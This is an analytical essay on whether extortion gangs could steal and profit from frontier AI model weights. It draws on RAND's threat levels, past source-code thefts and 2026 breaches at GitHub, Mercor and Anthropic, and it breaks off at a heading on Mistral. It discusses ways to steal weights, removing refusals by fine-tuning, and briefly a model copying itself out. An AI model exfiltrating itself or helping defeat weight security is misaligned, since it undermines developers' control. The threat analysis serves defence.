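# Would Criminal Extortion Groups Steal Frontier AI Model Weights, and Could They Profit?

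## Model weights, extortion groups and the ways a theft could pay

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learned in training. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily to produce them and store them as files on servers, so an intruder could in principle copy them. Extortion groups are criminals who demand money by threatening to publish, sell or lock a victim's data. Nobody has publicly documented such a group stealing the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time), so any judgment about whether a group would try, and whether it would profit, rests mostly on analogy.

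### What a copy contains and what it lacks

A language model turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the learned numbers used in these calculations. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. After training, the weights are fixed, and the model is a set of files plus a program that runs them. Anyone who loads both onto suitable hardware has the same model that the developer sells. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, makes the usual distinction between closed models, which outsiders reach only through a controlled interface, and open models, whose weights anyone may download, run, fine-tune or inspect. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run, fine-tune or inspect them without going through that interface.

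Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND, an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to RAND, someone with a copy of the weights needs only two more things. One is computing power for inference (running the finished model), which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network into which the weights fit, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, gave the same list in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). He added some machine-learning know-how, but thought all of it minor compared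 with the cost of training. He also pointed out that the developer's safeguards stop working after a theft, because nobody monitors the thief's queries and fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

The half-cent figure is a little misleading for a criminal, though, because it is a running cost that assumes the machines are already there. RAND assumed that a frontier model occupies terabytes, and a single terabyte needs thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A thief would therefore have to rent or buy a fair amount of hardware to run the model at all, and much more to serve it to paying customers.

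A copy of the weights does not include the training data, the training code, or the people who know how to repeat the training. In a short post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee argued that weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer built the model. But if a model had been trained on the developer's internal documents, he added, someone who prompted it well might extract trade secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of methods, also notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Either way, the thief has one finished model and, unlike the developer, cannot make its successor.

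### How an extortion group works

Extortion groups typically break in by using a stolen password, deceiving an employee or exploiting software that the victim failed to update. From the first machine, they work their way to servers that hold sensitive data and copy it to their own, which is called exfiltration. Traditionally, they then deploy ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's files so that the group can charge for the key. In data-leak extortion, which can be used with or without encryption, the group demands payment in return for not publishing the data it copied. If a victim refuses, the group may add it to a leak site, a web page where the group names its victims and publishes or auctions their data.

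Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* describes one such negotiation. The hackers took about half a million files, including financial reports, bank details and personal information about executives. They had an AI agent review the company's finances, and demanded about $500,000, the amount it estimated the company could afford. The company's representative replied that victims of such attacks usually paid $60,000 to $80,000. The agent then suggested presenting the payment as insurance rather than a penalty. A researcher at Gambit Security, which uncovered the affair, recommended good backups, which help against ransomware but don't protect files that have already been stolen.

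The price in that case depended on the victim's finances and its fear of disclosure, so the hackers did not need to know what the files would sell for on the open market. Most stolen corporate data would probably sell for very little there. A group that held a developer's weights could bargain with the developer in the same way, or it could look for an outside buyer, which is a quite different business.

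### The argument in three premises

Discussions of weight theft often treat three questions as one: whether an extortion group would want the weights, whether it could take them, and whether it could make money from them. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no. A gang that copies everything it can reach might take weights it wasn't looking for. A hacker who wants them for fame may not care about money, and a competent gang may steal them and then find that nobody will pay.

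For a group that steals for a living, the case for expecting a theft needs three premises:

1. The group can reach the weights and copy them out.
2. Someone will pay for them (the developer, a rival company or a state), or the group gains by using or leaking them itself.
3. The return beats what the group could earn from easier loot, after allowing for the risk of arrest.

All three premises have to hold. The second is easier to satisfy than it may look, because one good route is enough. If no rival company will buy the weights, the developer might still pay a ransom. Each later section tests one premise or one route within the second.

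The third premise is a comparison, and some rough arithmetic helps to see what drives it. Let p be the chance that the operation succeeds, V the money that the group collects if it does, C the cost of the operation, and R the expected cost of arrest (its probability times whatever the group would give to avoid it). The theft makes sense if

pV − C − R

is greater than the profit from the group's next best job. RAND's budget for a serious criminal operation runs up to $1 million. At the top of that range a ransom of $500,000 would lose money even if success were certain. A sale at $100 million, the sort of price that Banerjee imagines a state paying, would cover the cost with a success rate of one in a hundred, leaving arrest aside. So a great deal turns on V, and V is the quantity for which there is the least evidence.

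LLMjacking, the use or resale of someone else's access to AI models, looks like an attractive alternative to stealing model weights. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant describe one gang that breaks into companies' cloud accounts and another that pools the stolen access and resells it. A service named Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. One supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

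The victim's loss doesn't show how much the criminals earn. They would have to sell nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to bring in a million dollars. Victims also notice and revoke the stolen keys, while nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights. But thieves usually get in with a stolen cloud credential, need no hardware of their own, and can use current models without breaking into a developer's servers.

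### What attackers of this size can do

The main source for the first premise is RAND, which sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity. Each level covers operations roughly comparable to the one listed for it in the table, or weaker.

| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
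| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from fields that include human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
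| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Criminal syndicates are rated OC3. RAND's examples at that level include many world-renowned criminal hacker groups, alongside terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and Nevo mentioned the large Russian groups that steal intellectual property or install ransomware. However, the scale rates individual operations, so the same gang's untargeted or low-priority attacks count as OC2, such as scanning the internet for one weakness and robbing whoever has it. Trying to steal a frontier developer's weights would presumably take the full OC3 effort.

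RAND consulted experts on how likely an operation at each level would be to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. For OC3, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and widening a foothold once inside were rated above 80 percent. Eleven more methods were rated between 60 and 80 percent, including finding a previously unknown software flaw, using exposed credentials, tampering with outside code that the developer builds into its own, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Nine methods fell in the lowest range, up to 20 percent, including an armed break-in and planting a spy among the job candidates.

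These scores make theft look more likely than it is. They are for attacks on an average technology company with only widely available protection, which RAND calls SL1, the lowest of five security levels that correspond to its attacker scale. Success meant completing one useful step towards the weights, and a theft can take several. If five independent steps each had a 70 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 17 percent. Because OC3 includes both gangs and insiders, each score describes whichever of them is best at that method. Repeated attempts do raise the risk, however. If ten groups each had an independent 10 percent chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed is about two in three.

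Nevo did a similar calculation for staff. An extortion group with money for bribes needs only one employee to leak the weights. If a developer gives 50 employees full read access and is 98 percent confident that each one won't leak, the chance that at least one will is still almost two thirds.

All of this dates from 2024, and developers have tightened their defences since. RAND's SL3, the level at which a system can likely thwart OC3 attackers, calls for tight central control over where the weights are kept, software interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people for sensitive access, and two independent layers of defence. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary based on one writer's judgement rather than an audit, rates frontier companies' security at roughly this level, enough to disrupt syndicates but not states. It also lists several lapses at Anthropic that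 spring.

Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, with security measures meant to protect weights against attackers other than states. That same month, it amended the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, whereas RAND's SL3 covers insiders generally. This matters here because an extortion group would look to bribe an engineer. AI Lab Watch, which scrutinizes developers' commitments, is more critical of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's framework only recommends security levels, from about SL2 to SL4, and AI Lab Watch thinks it gives no reason to find the plans credible.

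Attackers have improved too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit has shrunk from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. RAND defined its syndicates by headcount and budget, and ten people with a strong AI model can probably do more now than ten people could in 2024. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's five definitions word for word and had experts score again, this time for algorithmic methods. The experts thought that even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed credentials and misconfigurations or use social engineering. That finding does not carry over directly to weights, because a terabyte of data can't leak in a conversation the way a method can.

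So an OC3 group has decent odds of succeeding at many single steps against a poorly defended company. Its odds of completing the whole theft against a frontier developer are unknown, but probably much lower. Theft is still credible enough that it matters whether a group could profit from it.

### Who would try, and what they would hope to gain

Nevo told Rodriguez that attackers at the lower levels usually want money or do it "for the lols", and he called the second motive surprisingly common. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, likewise puts "opportunistic, financially driven criminals" at the bottom of the range. Neither Nevo nor the summary explains how these attackers would make money from the weights. Nevo did say weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, but his reasoning starts from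 what they cost to make, and a thief would earn only what someone would pay.

When asked whether weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives, Nevo said it depends on how they are used. He said a state might gain years on its competitors, and a terrorist can do the same harm with last year's model. He did not consider sellers, for whom timing matters a good deal because each new release gives buyers another reason to wait or offer less.

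Banerjee came closer to describing how a thief could profit, though he warned that he had written the post in a hurry. He listed seven possibilities. A thief might sell access to the stolen model, learn from it how the developer works, strip out its safeguards for misuse, sell it to a state, get hold of a model before its release, or publish it out of conviction that AI should be open. The seventh possibility is that the model copies itself out. One reader objected that the first two were reasons not to steal, which is fair, since Banerjee raises them mainly to dismiss them.

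On resale he guessed that a state might pay $100 million or more, and then doubted that there was much money in it, on three grounds:

- Open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the frontier, in which case a buyer gains little over what it can download for nothing. (The British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of about five months for one leading open model, on cyber tasks, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.)
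- The buyer could not earn the price back by selling access. Even Russia, he argued, lacks the computing infrastructure to match OpenAI's prices, and if the stolen model were an unreleased one, the developer would release its best model and undercut the thief.
- The weights alone would teach the buyer little about how to build the next model.

He added that the only potential buyers would be countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

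The $100 million figure is not based on a transaction, so it is weak evidence either way. The grounds for doubt are stronger, but they apply to some thefts more than others. The first does not apply to an unreleased model that is well ahead of anything on offer. Banerjee himself saw decent value in such a model if it speeds up AI research. The second assumes that the buyer wants customers, and an intelligence service may not. A company that does want customers also risks detection, because a developer can train its model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on any suspicious product. Banerjee raised this risk in connection with states.

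The post barely discusses criminals. In a footnote, Banerjee considers whether better hacking tools might make weak attackers strong enough to steal from a developer. He calls this very unlikely and says that states would worry him more anyway. That comparison is about how much harm a thief could do, and a gang that could do less harm than a state can still make a profit.

His list also omits ransom, which extortion groups already know how to collect. Two of his three doubts do not apply to ransom, because a developer that pays to keep its weights private does not need to resell them or learn from them. The doubt about open models applies in part, since the developer loses less from publication if people can already download something nearly as good. Nobody has put a price on that loss. The closest thing to a test is the theft of source code, which companies also spend heavily to write and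 thieves have also threatened to publish.

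## What extortion groups did with stolen source code

Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer turns into a working program. Companies keep it in repositories, which are folders that also preserve every earlier version. Criminals have often stolen source code, and those thefts provide some evidence about V, the money a thief collects.

The evidence is patchy. The sizes and prices given for the thefts of 2021 to 2023 come from press reports at the time, and most of these figures originated with the thieves, who had reason to exaggerate. The victims usually confirmed the break-in but no other details.

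### Thieves who published the code

Lapsus$ is a loosely organized group that used to announce its thefts on the messaging service Telegram. In February 2022 it broke into Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI models, and claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data. Lapsus$ told Nvidia to remove a limit on how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, which Nvidia had added because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. The group then demanded that Nvidia open-source its graphics drivers (the software through which a computer controls the card) and threatened to release chip design files.

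Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to leak it. The company did not give in. It released part of its Linux driver as open source that May, but no public evidence links the release to the demand. Lapsus$ published some of what it had, including code for DLSS, a feature that sharpens the picture in games. Other criminals then used Nvidia signing certificates from the leak to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. Neither demand would have earned the group money directly, although it reportedly also tried to sell a way around the mining limit.

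A few days later, Lapsus$ posted about 190 gigabytes from Samsung, which confirmed that the files included source code for its Galaxy phones. Later in March the group posted about 37 gigabytes from Microsoft, mainly code for the search engine Bing and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft said that the intruder had gained limited access through one account, and that the company does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security. Neither company reported a ransom demand, and the group apparently never asked for payment, so it is hard to learn anything about the price of code from these two thefts.

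The security firm NCC Group found that Lapsus$ targeted companies' repository servers and concentrated on application code and proprietary technical information, so the group presumably sought the code deliberately. Its claims of theft also tend to be true. Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included* names Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft among the companies that confirmed losses after the group announced them.

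In June 2021, thieves stole about 780 gigabytes of data from the games company Electronic Arts, including the code of the football game FIFA 21 and of Frostbite, the engine behind many of the company's games. They had bought a stolen login cookie for $10, used it to enter the company's internal chat, and persuaded IT support staff to let them into the network. They offered the data for sale at $28 million. When no buyer came forward, they tried to extort Electronic Arts, which did not pay, and in July they published the data online. As far as anyone knows, they made no money from the theft.

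In December 2023, the ransomware group Rhysida put data stolen from Insomniac Games, a Sony-owned studio, up for auction. The auction ran for a week, with a starting price of 50 bitcoin, then about $2 million. Afterward, Rhysida published about 1.67 terabytes of files, which included material on games in development, among them one about the Marvel character Wolverine, as well as passports and other personal documents of staff. Rhysida said the release was 98 percent of what it had taken, which left open whether it had sold the rest. Even if it had, a sale of two percent of the files would be weak evidence that anyone wanted to buy all of them.

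Lapsus$ did the same to Checkmarx, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. Random Chaos' *Checkmarx confirms LAPSUS$ leaked 96GB of stolen GitHub data*, which relays a BleepingComputer report, traces the theft to credentials another group stole in March 2026. The files appeared on Lapsus$'s extortion portal, so Checkmarx probably refused or ignored a demand, but no ransom figure is public.

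### A sale that nobody could confirm

Only one group has a plausible claim to have sold a large body of stolen code. In February 2021 it attacked CD Projekt Red, the Polish studio behind The Witcher and Cyberpunk 2077, encrypting some of the studio's systems and leaving a note that threatened to sell or publish the code of its games. The studio published the note, said it would not negotiate, and restored its systems from backups.

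The thieves then opened an auction on a criminal forum, with a starting bid of $1 million and a buy-it-now price of $7 million. Within days they closed it and announced that they had accepted an offer from outside the forum, on the condition that they not sell the code to anyone else. KELA, a firm that monitors such forums, spotted the announcement, but neither the buyer nor the price ever became public.

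They may have been telling the truth, but a seller who attracts no bids has a motive to announce a private sale, since it avoids embarrassment and makes the next auction look more promising. In June the studio warned that data from the attack was circulating online, and people were soon sharing code from its games. Any buyer would therefore have had exclusive access for about four months.

### GitHub's code, on sale from May to August

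GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts code for millions of programmers as well as its own. According to GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026), the company discovered on 18 May that a malicious extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, had compromised an employee's computer. The intruder had copied internal repositories and claimed to have about 3,800, a count GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies the extension as an altered version of Nx Console and describes the stolen data as proprietary source code and internal configuration data. GitHub found no evidence of harm to customers' own repositories, though some internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations.

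The thief was TeamPCP, which specialises in supply-chain attacks. It breaks into many organisations at once by tampering with software they install. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the group hides malware in a tool that programmers use, steals the credentials of those who install it, and uses these to hide malware in the tools those programmers maintain, which repeats the cycle. Security experts told Krebs that TeamPCP is more a mixture of people from several gangs who sometimes work together than a gang of its own.

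By 19 May the group was advertising the code on a cybercrime forum for at least $50,000. It promised to sell to one buyer and then delete its copy. In the post, which The Hacker News quotes, the group said that this was "not a ransom" and that it did not care about extorting GitHub. It also said it would probably retire soon and would leak everything for free if nobody bought it. MyBroadband reports that the group ruled out low offers and was willing to send samples to interested buyers.

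A second figure, $95,000, appeared soon afterwards, and accounts of it conflict. The Hacker News says that Lapsus$ joined the sale and that the two groups were asking $95,000 together. Hackread's *GitHub Hacked* (2026) gives it as TeamPCP's price. A journalist who interviewed a member of the group noted that $95,000 was, by the group's own account, the highest offer it had received. The last version would be by far the most informative, because an offer suggests that somebody was willing to pay. But only the sellers vouch for it, and they had a reason to make other buyers think that the bidding had nearly doubled.

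Nobody seems to have completed the purchase. On 13 June Lapsus$ listed the repositories on its leak site. Security Arsenal's *GITHUB INTERNAL* (2026) reproduces the entry, in which the group again says it is not demanding a ransom and promises to leak the code for free if nobody buys it. Daily Security Review speculates that the group had spent the weeks since May sorting and valuing the material, but a simpler explanation is that the code had not sold. GitHub has not confirmed any of the entry's claims about hundreds of compromised employees and millions of affected users.

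In August someone offered the code yet again, for $65,000. IT之家's *GitHub 被盗内部源代码现身暗网，标价 6.5 万美元售卖*, a Chinese report that relays the technology site Cyber Kendra, describes samples that included a list of about 3,800 repository names, a directory of the main application that runs GitHub, and several archives with the names of internal projects. The archives carried the identifiers that GitHub's software gives to each saved version, which would fit a bulk copy better than a handmade forgery. The seller may have been one of the original thieves or someone who had obtained a copy.

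SOCRadar's *GitHub Ransomware Attack* (2026), an entry in a security firm's tracker, lists the theft as "Data Leaked". The tracker may have counted samples as a leak, since a seller is unlikely to have asked $65,000 in August for code that Lapsus$ had released in full in June. None of these accounts confirms a sale or a full release, so the threat to leak the code for free had apparently not been carried out after more than two months.

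On 26 August Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports 14 charges in all. One charge against the younger man is for dealing in criminal proceeds worth $100,000 or more. That figure probably reflects how the law grades the offence rather than how much the group earned. Investigators estimate that cleaning up after the whole campaign cost victims hundreds of millions of dollars.

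### Why the group preferred a quick sale

An extortion group would usually have sent GitHub a demand. In *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, Yalon asked a member called "T" why the group had not done so. T answered that the group wanted money as quickly as possible and sold to whoever came first. He said that if GitHub had wanted to keep the code private, it could have matched the other offers or asked for the final price.

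T said that TeamPCP began by encrypting files and extorting their owners. He said it stopped encrypting because it earned the same without it, in much less time and with less disruption to the victims' business. It worked with Lapsus$ and others, he said, because such connections make it easier to sell data fast. He claimed not to mind when owners cancel their stolen credentials, because the group would find another way in.

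T's account is unverified. He spoke for himself, not for the group, the published text is a machine translation from Hebrew, and he had an interest in looking like a businessman rather than a blackmailer. He told Yalon that the members didn't want to be rich and that some had started donating their profits. Krebs gives "T" as the username of one of the arrested men, who described himself as the group's spokesman, but does not mention the interview.

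T's denial that the group extorts anyone is also hard to accept. Jacobs (2026), in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale*, reports that TeamPCP often conducts ransomware and data-leak extortion. Offering to sell a company's secrets and promising to publish them if nobody buys pressures the company, whether or not the seller calls it a ransom. T more or less admitted this when he said GitHub was welcome to bid.

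The economic reasoning is still believable. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of getting $500,000 from a victim after two months of negotiation, or an 80 percent chance of getting $50,000 from a buyer within a week. The ransom has the higher expected value, $50,000 against $40,000. But the quick sale leaves seven more weeks for other victims, and a group whose malware has reached more than a thousand organisations has more victims than it has time to pursue.

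A group that had stolen a frontier model would hold one item possibly worth far more than everything else it had stolen, so it would have good reason to spend months negotiating. TeamPCP's habits are therefore weak evidence that a thief would sell weights cheaply, though they are better evidence of what might happen if a similar group came across weights by accident during a larger campaign.

### The cases side by side

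| Victim | What the thieves took | Demand or asking price | Did the owner pay? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD Projekt Red, 2021 | Code of several games | Ransom of unknown size, then an auction from $1 million, or $7 million to end it | No | Thieves claimed a private sale; the code circulated online within months |
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | About 780 GB, including FIFA 21 and Frostbite | $28 million, then an attempt at extortion | No | Thieves published it |
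| Nvidia, 2022 | About 1 TB, by the group's count | Remove the mining limit; open the drivers | No | Lapsus$ published part |
| Samsung, 2022 | About 190 GB, including code for Galaxy phones | None known | No known payment | Lapsus$ published it |
| Microsoft, 2022 | About 37 GB, mainly Bing and Cortana | None known | No known payment | Lapsus$ published it |
| Insomniac Games, 2023 | About 1.7 TB of game files and staff documents | Auction from 50 bitcoin, about $2 million | No known payment | Rhysida published nearly all of it |
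| Checkmarx, 2026 | 96 GB from private repositories | Not public | No known payment | Lapsus$ published it |
| GitHub, 2026 | About 3,800 internal repositories | $50,000, then $95,000, then $65,000 | No known payment | Still on sale in August; no confirmed buyer |

The payment column may well leave out companies that paid to keep their code private. A group that receives its ransom normally keeps its side of the bargain, at least in public, and the victim doesn't want to advertise the payment, so people hear mostly about thefts for which nobody paid. The absence of confirmed sales doesn't rule out sales either, because a buyer of stolen code would also want to stay hidden.

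The highest asking price was 560 times the lowest for broadly similar goods, so the sellers evidently had no market rate to go by. Electronic Arts' thieves asked the most and sold nothing. Rhysida asked for $2 million and later gave away at least 98 percent of the data. TeamPCP had the code of one of the most important companies in software and started at $50,000, or about $13 per repository. It also offered the code of the French AI developer Mistral for sale that spring. If companies or criminals were eager to buy stolen code, prices would probably have settled at a higher level, and sellers would not have had to keep relisting the same files.

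Stolen code can be compared with the private code that AI developers now buy legally to train their models. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) repeats a report by MIT Technology Review about a founder who received roughly $25,000 for the codebase of his failed cryptocurrency company and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its messages and documents. In the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, Google bid $10 million and won the carrier's corporate data, which included about 30 million lines of code and well over 100 million emails. TeamPCP asked about twice as much for GitHub's repositories as the founder received for his obscure start-up's code. Legitimate buyers would want proof that the seller owned the code, which no thief could supply, and without such buyers the price has to be low.

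TeamPCP could still make money at these prices because it had already built the malware and poisoned the tools, so adding GitHub as a victim cost it almost nothing extra. An operation aimed at a single developer would have to recover its whole cost from one theft. If it cost $1 million, RAND's maximum for a serious criminal operation, a sale at $95,000 would recover less than a tenth of that.

### Code opens doors, and weights do the work

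Those prices are not a fair guide to the value of weights, because people would mostly buy weights and source code for different reasons.

Criminals often buy source code to help them break into systems. Programmers leave passwords and access keys in their repositories, and the code shows how a system works and where it is weak. SOCRadar's *TeamPCP GitHub Breach* (2026) lists ways an attacker could use GitHub's code: looking for flaws before GitHub fixes them, finding a route into the software GitHub distributes, impersonating colleagues to its staff, and trying any credentials left in the files. Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta’s GitHub* reports that after hackers took code from Meta's repositories in the autumn of 2026, the company replaced the secrets it found in them.

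An attack on Railway, a company that runs other companies' software in the cloud, shows how intruders can use stolen source code to commit further thefts. Inc. Russia summarises Railway's account. On 20 October 2026 intruders used a previously unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' programs to obtain internal credentials. They used these to copy part of Railway's source code, which they studied for another way in. They found a second flaw, in how some of Railway's systems trusted each other. It gave them credentials to decrypt customers' settings, where companies keep passwords and keys, in up to 1.85 percent of workspaces. They looked specifically for keys to AI services and ran up about $740,000 in fraudulent charges with the ones they stole. The code earned them nothing by itself and they apparently never tried to sell it, but they could not easily have found the second flaw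 without it.

Model weights contain no passwords and no description of the developer's network, so they would not help a thief break into the developer again or into its customers, as stolen source code can. The nearest equivalent is that someone with a copy could search in private, for as long as they like, for prompts that defeat the model's refusals, and then try them on the developer's own service. That might interest a few criminals, but it would hardly replace the demand from people who want to break into networks, who are probably the main customers for code like GitHub's.

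Stolen code also loses value faster than stolen weights. GitHub replaced its most important credentials on the day it discovered the theft and the day after. The following week it replaced the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines, and told customers to expect more frequent security updates. Each step made the stolen repositories less useful to an intruder, so TeamPCP had another reason to hurry besides the one T gave. Nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights, so it loses value only as better models appear, over months rather than days.

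Unlike most stolen source code, model weights work as a product straight away. GitHub's code would not let a buyer open a second GitHub, because the company also depends on its servers, its staff and the code that millions of users have stored there. Somebody could run a stolen game more easily, but no shop would sell it. There are exceptions, such as the mining limit, where a working bypass would have had immediate value to every miner with the right card.

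Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March 2026 by leaving a debugging file in a routine update. Competitors could read the tool's architecture, see which features were coming and look at internal data on how the models performed. But Claude Code sends requests to Anthropic's models, which stayed on Anthropic's servers, so anybody who built a copy from the leaked code would still have needed a model to put behind it. A rival with the weights would have had the model and could have written a tool for it fairly easily.

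The prices for stolen code therefore probably understate what a willing buyer would pay for weights, and may understate what the owner would pay by even more. Much of the harm from a code theft is done as soon as the thief has the files. GitHub had to replace its keys whether or not it paid, because it could not trust a criminal's promise to delete them, so paying would have saved it little. A theft of weights would not itself force a developer to replace any keys. Most of the developer's loss would come later, when somebody published or used the model, so it would gain more by paying the thief not to release the weights.

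Stolen model weights resemble stolen source code in that a thief can copy either without limit, so no buyer can be sure of exclusive possession. CD Projekt Red's thieves promised a buyer exclusivity, but the code got out anyway. TeamPCP offered to delete its copy, but several people from different gangs may have held one, and the files were still for sale three months later. Anyone considering paying $100 million for a stolen model would have to allow for the chance that the seller would soon sell it again.

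Both goods are also stolen, and their owners can recognise them. Other games studios and software firms could make the most use of Frostbite or GitHub's code, but there is no public sign that any of them made an offer. They have lawyers, employees who might talk, and more to lose than the code is worth. The problem is no smaller for weights, and it would be rather worse for a company that wanted to sell access to a stolen model, because of the hidden passphrases that Banerjee described.

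## What criminals have taken from AI companies so far

Programmers at AI companies install the same free tools as other programmers, so TeamPCP's poisoned packages reached several of these companies in the spring of 2026. The group and its partners stole source code, personal data and passwords, and may also have learned something about how developers train their models. They are not known to have taken any weights.

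### Mercor and the auction that disappeared

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. A supplier like this could be a good target for a thief looking for trade secrets, because competing developers all have to tell it what they want their models to learn.

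The attackers reached Mercor through other people's software. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and through it obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI models. In late March it used them to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM. These stayed online for only about 40 minutes, but they collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them, and many companies install new versions automatically. Mercor said that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) relays a report that the intruder got into Mercor's network with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service for connecting to private networks.

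Lapsus$ then put Mercor on its leak site and offered the data at auction. It claimed to have about four terabytes:

- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a user database of 211 gigabytes
- about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, including passports

The samples the group published appeared to include Slack messages, records from an internal ticketing system and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer Nolan's questions about the group's claims, so the reported sizes are the group's own figures.

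The Lapsus$ of 2026 may also not be the group that stole from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft in 2022. KELA's *The BreachForums Succession Wars* (2026), a study of the forums where these groups trade, reports no identified link between the two. If new people are using the old name, the original group's record of true claims is no reason to believe them. Mercor's confirmation and the samples are better evidence that they had something substantial.

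Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. According to The Next Web, which relays reporting by Wired, the developers worried less about the personal data than about the exposure of how they select data, how they have people label it, and what they train for. The thieves may also have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, and on 1 April one plaintiff filed a class action against Mercor.

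Mercor lost work from a major customer and faced a lawsuit within about two weeks of the attack on LiteLLM, whether or not anyone ever published the full data. Paying could not have undone either, but Mercor might still have paid to keep the passports and interviews off the internet.

The listing for Mercor's data later disappeared from Lapsus$'s site. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* suggests that the hackers had found a buyer or that Mercor was negotiating with them, and stresses that neither explanation is confirmed. Both are plausible. Criminals can use stolen identity documents for fraud, so these had a more obvious market than source code does. Mercor also had reason to negotiate, since it had customers to reassure and 40,000 people who might sue. But CD Projekt Red's thieves also closed their auction early, and nobody has ever established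 what they were paid, if anything. The disappearance of the Mercor listing is therefore only weak evidence that anyone paid, and it doesn't indicate how much.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

A few weeks later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, and restricted it to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat, including a contractor for Anthropic, gained access on the day of the announcement. The group apparently guessed where to find the model, partly from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems.

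The word "leaked" in the headline is misleading. The group could send prompts to a running model and read its answers, but it did not have the weights, so it could not copy the model, sell it, or train away its refusals. Anthropic could also cut off the group's access as soon as it found the account or address its members were using.

The group reportedly kept using the model for some time but did not carry out cyberattacks with it. Similar access would give a criminal most of what he needed if he wanted a strong hacking model for a month. He would need a contractor willing to share information and a good guess, rather than a way to copy enormous files out of a guarded network. Each such opportunity makes stolen weights slightly less attractive to people who only want to use a model.

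### Mistral's code for $25,000

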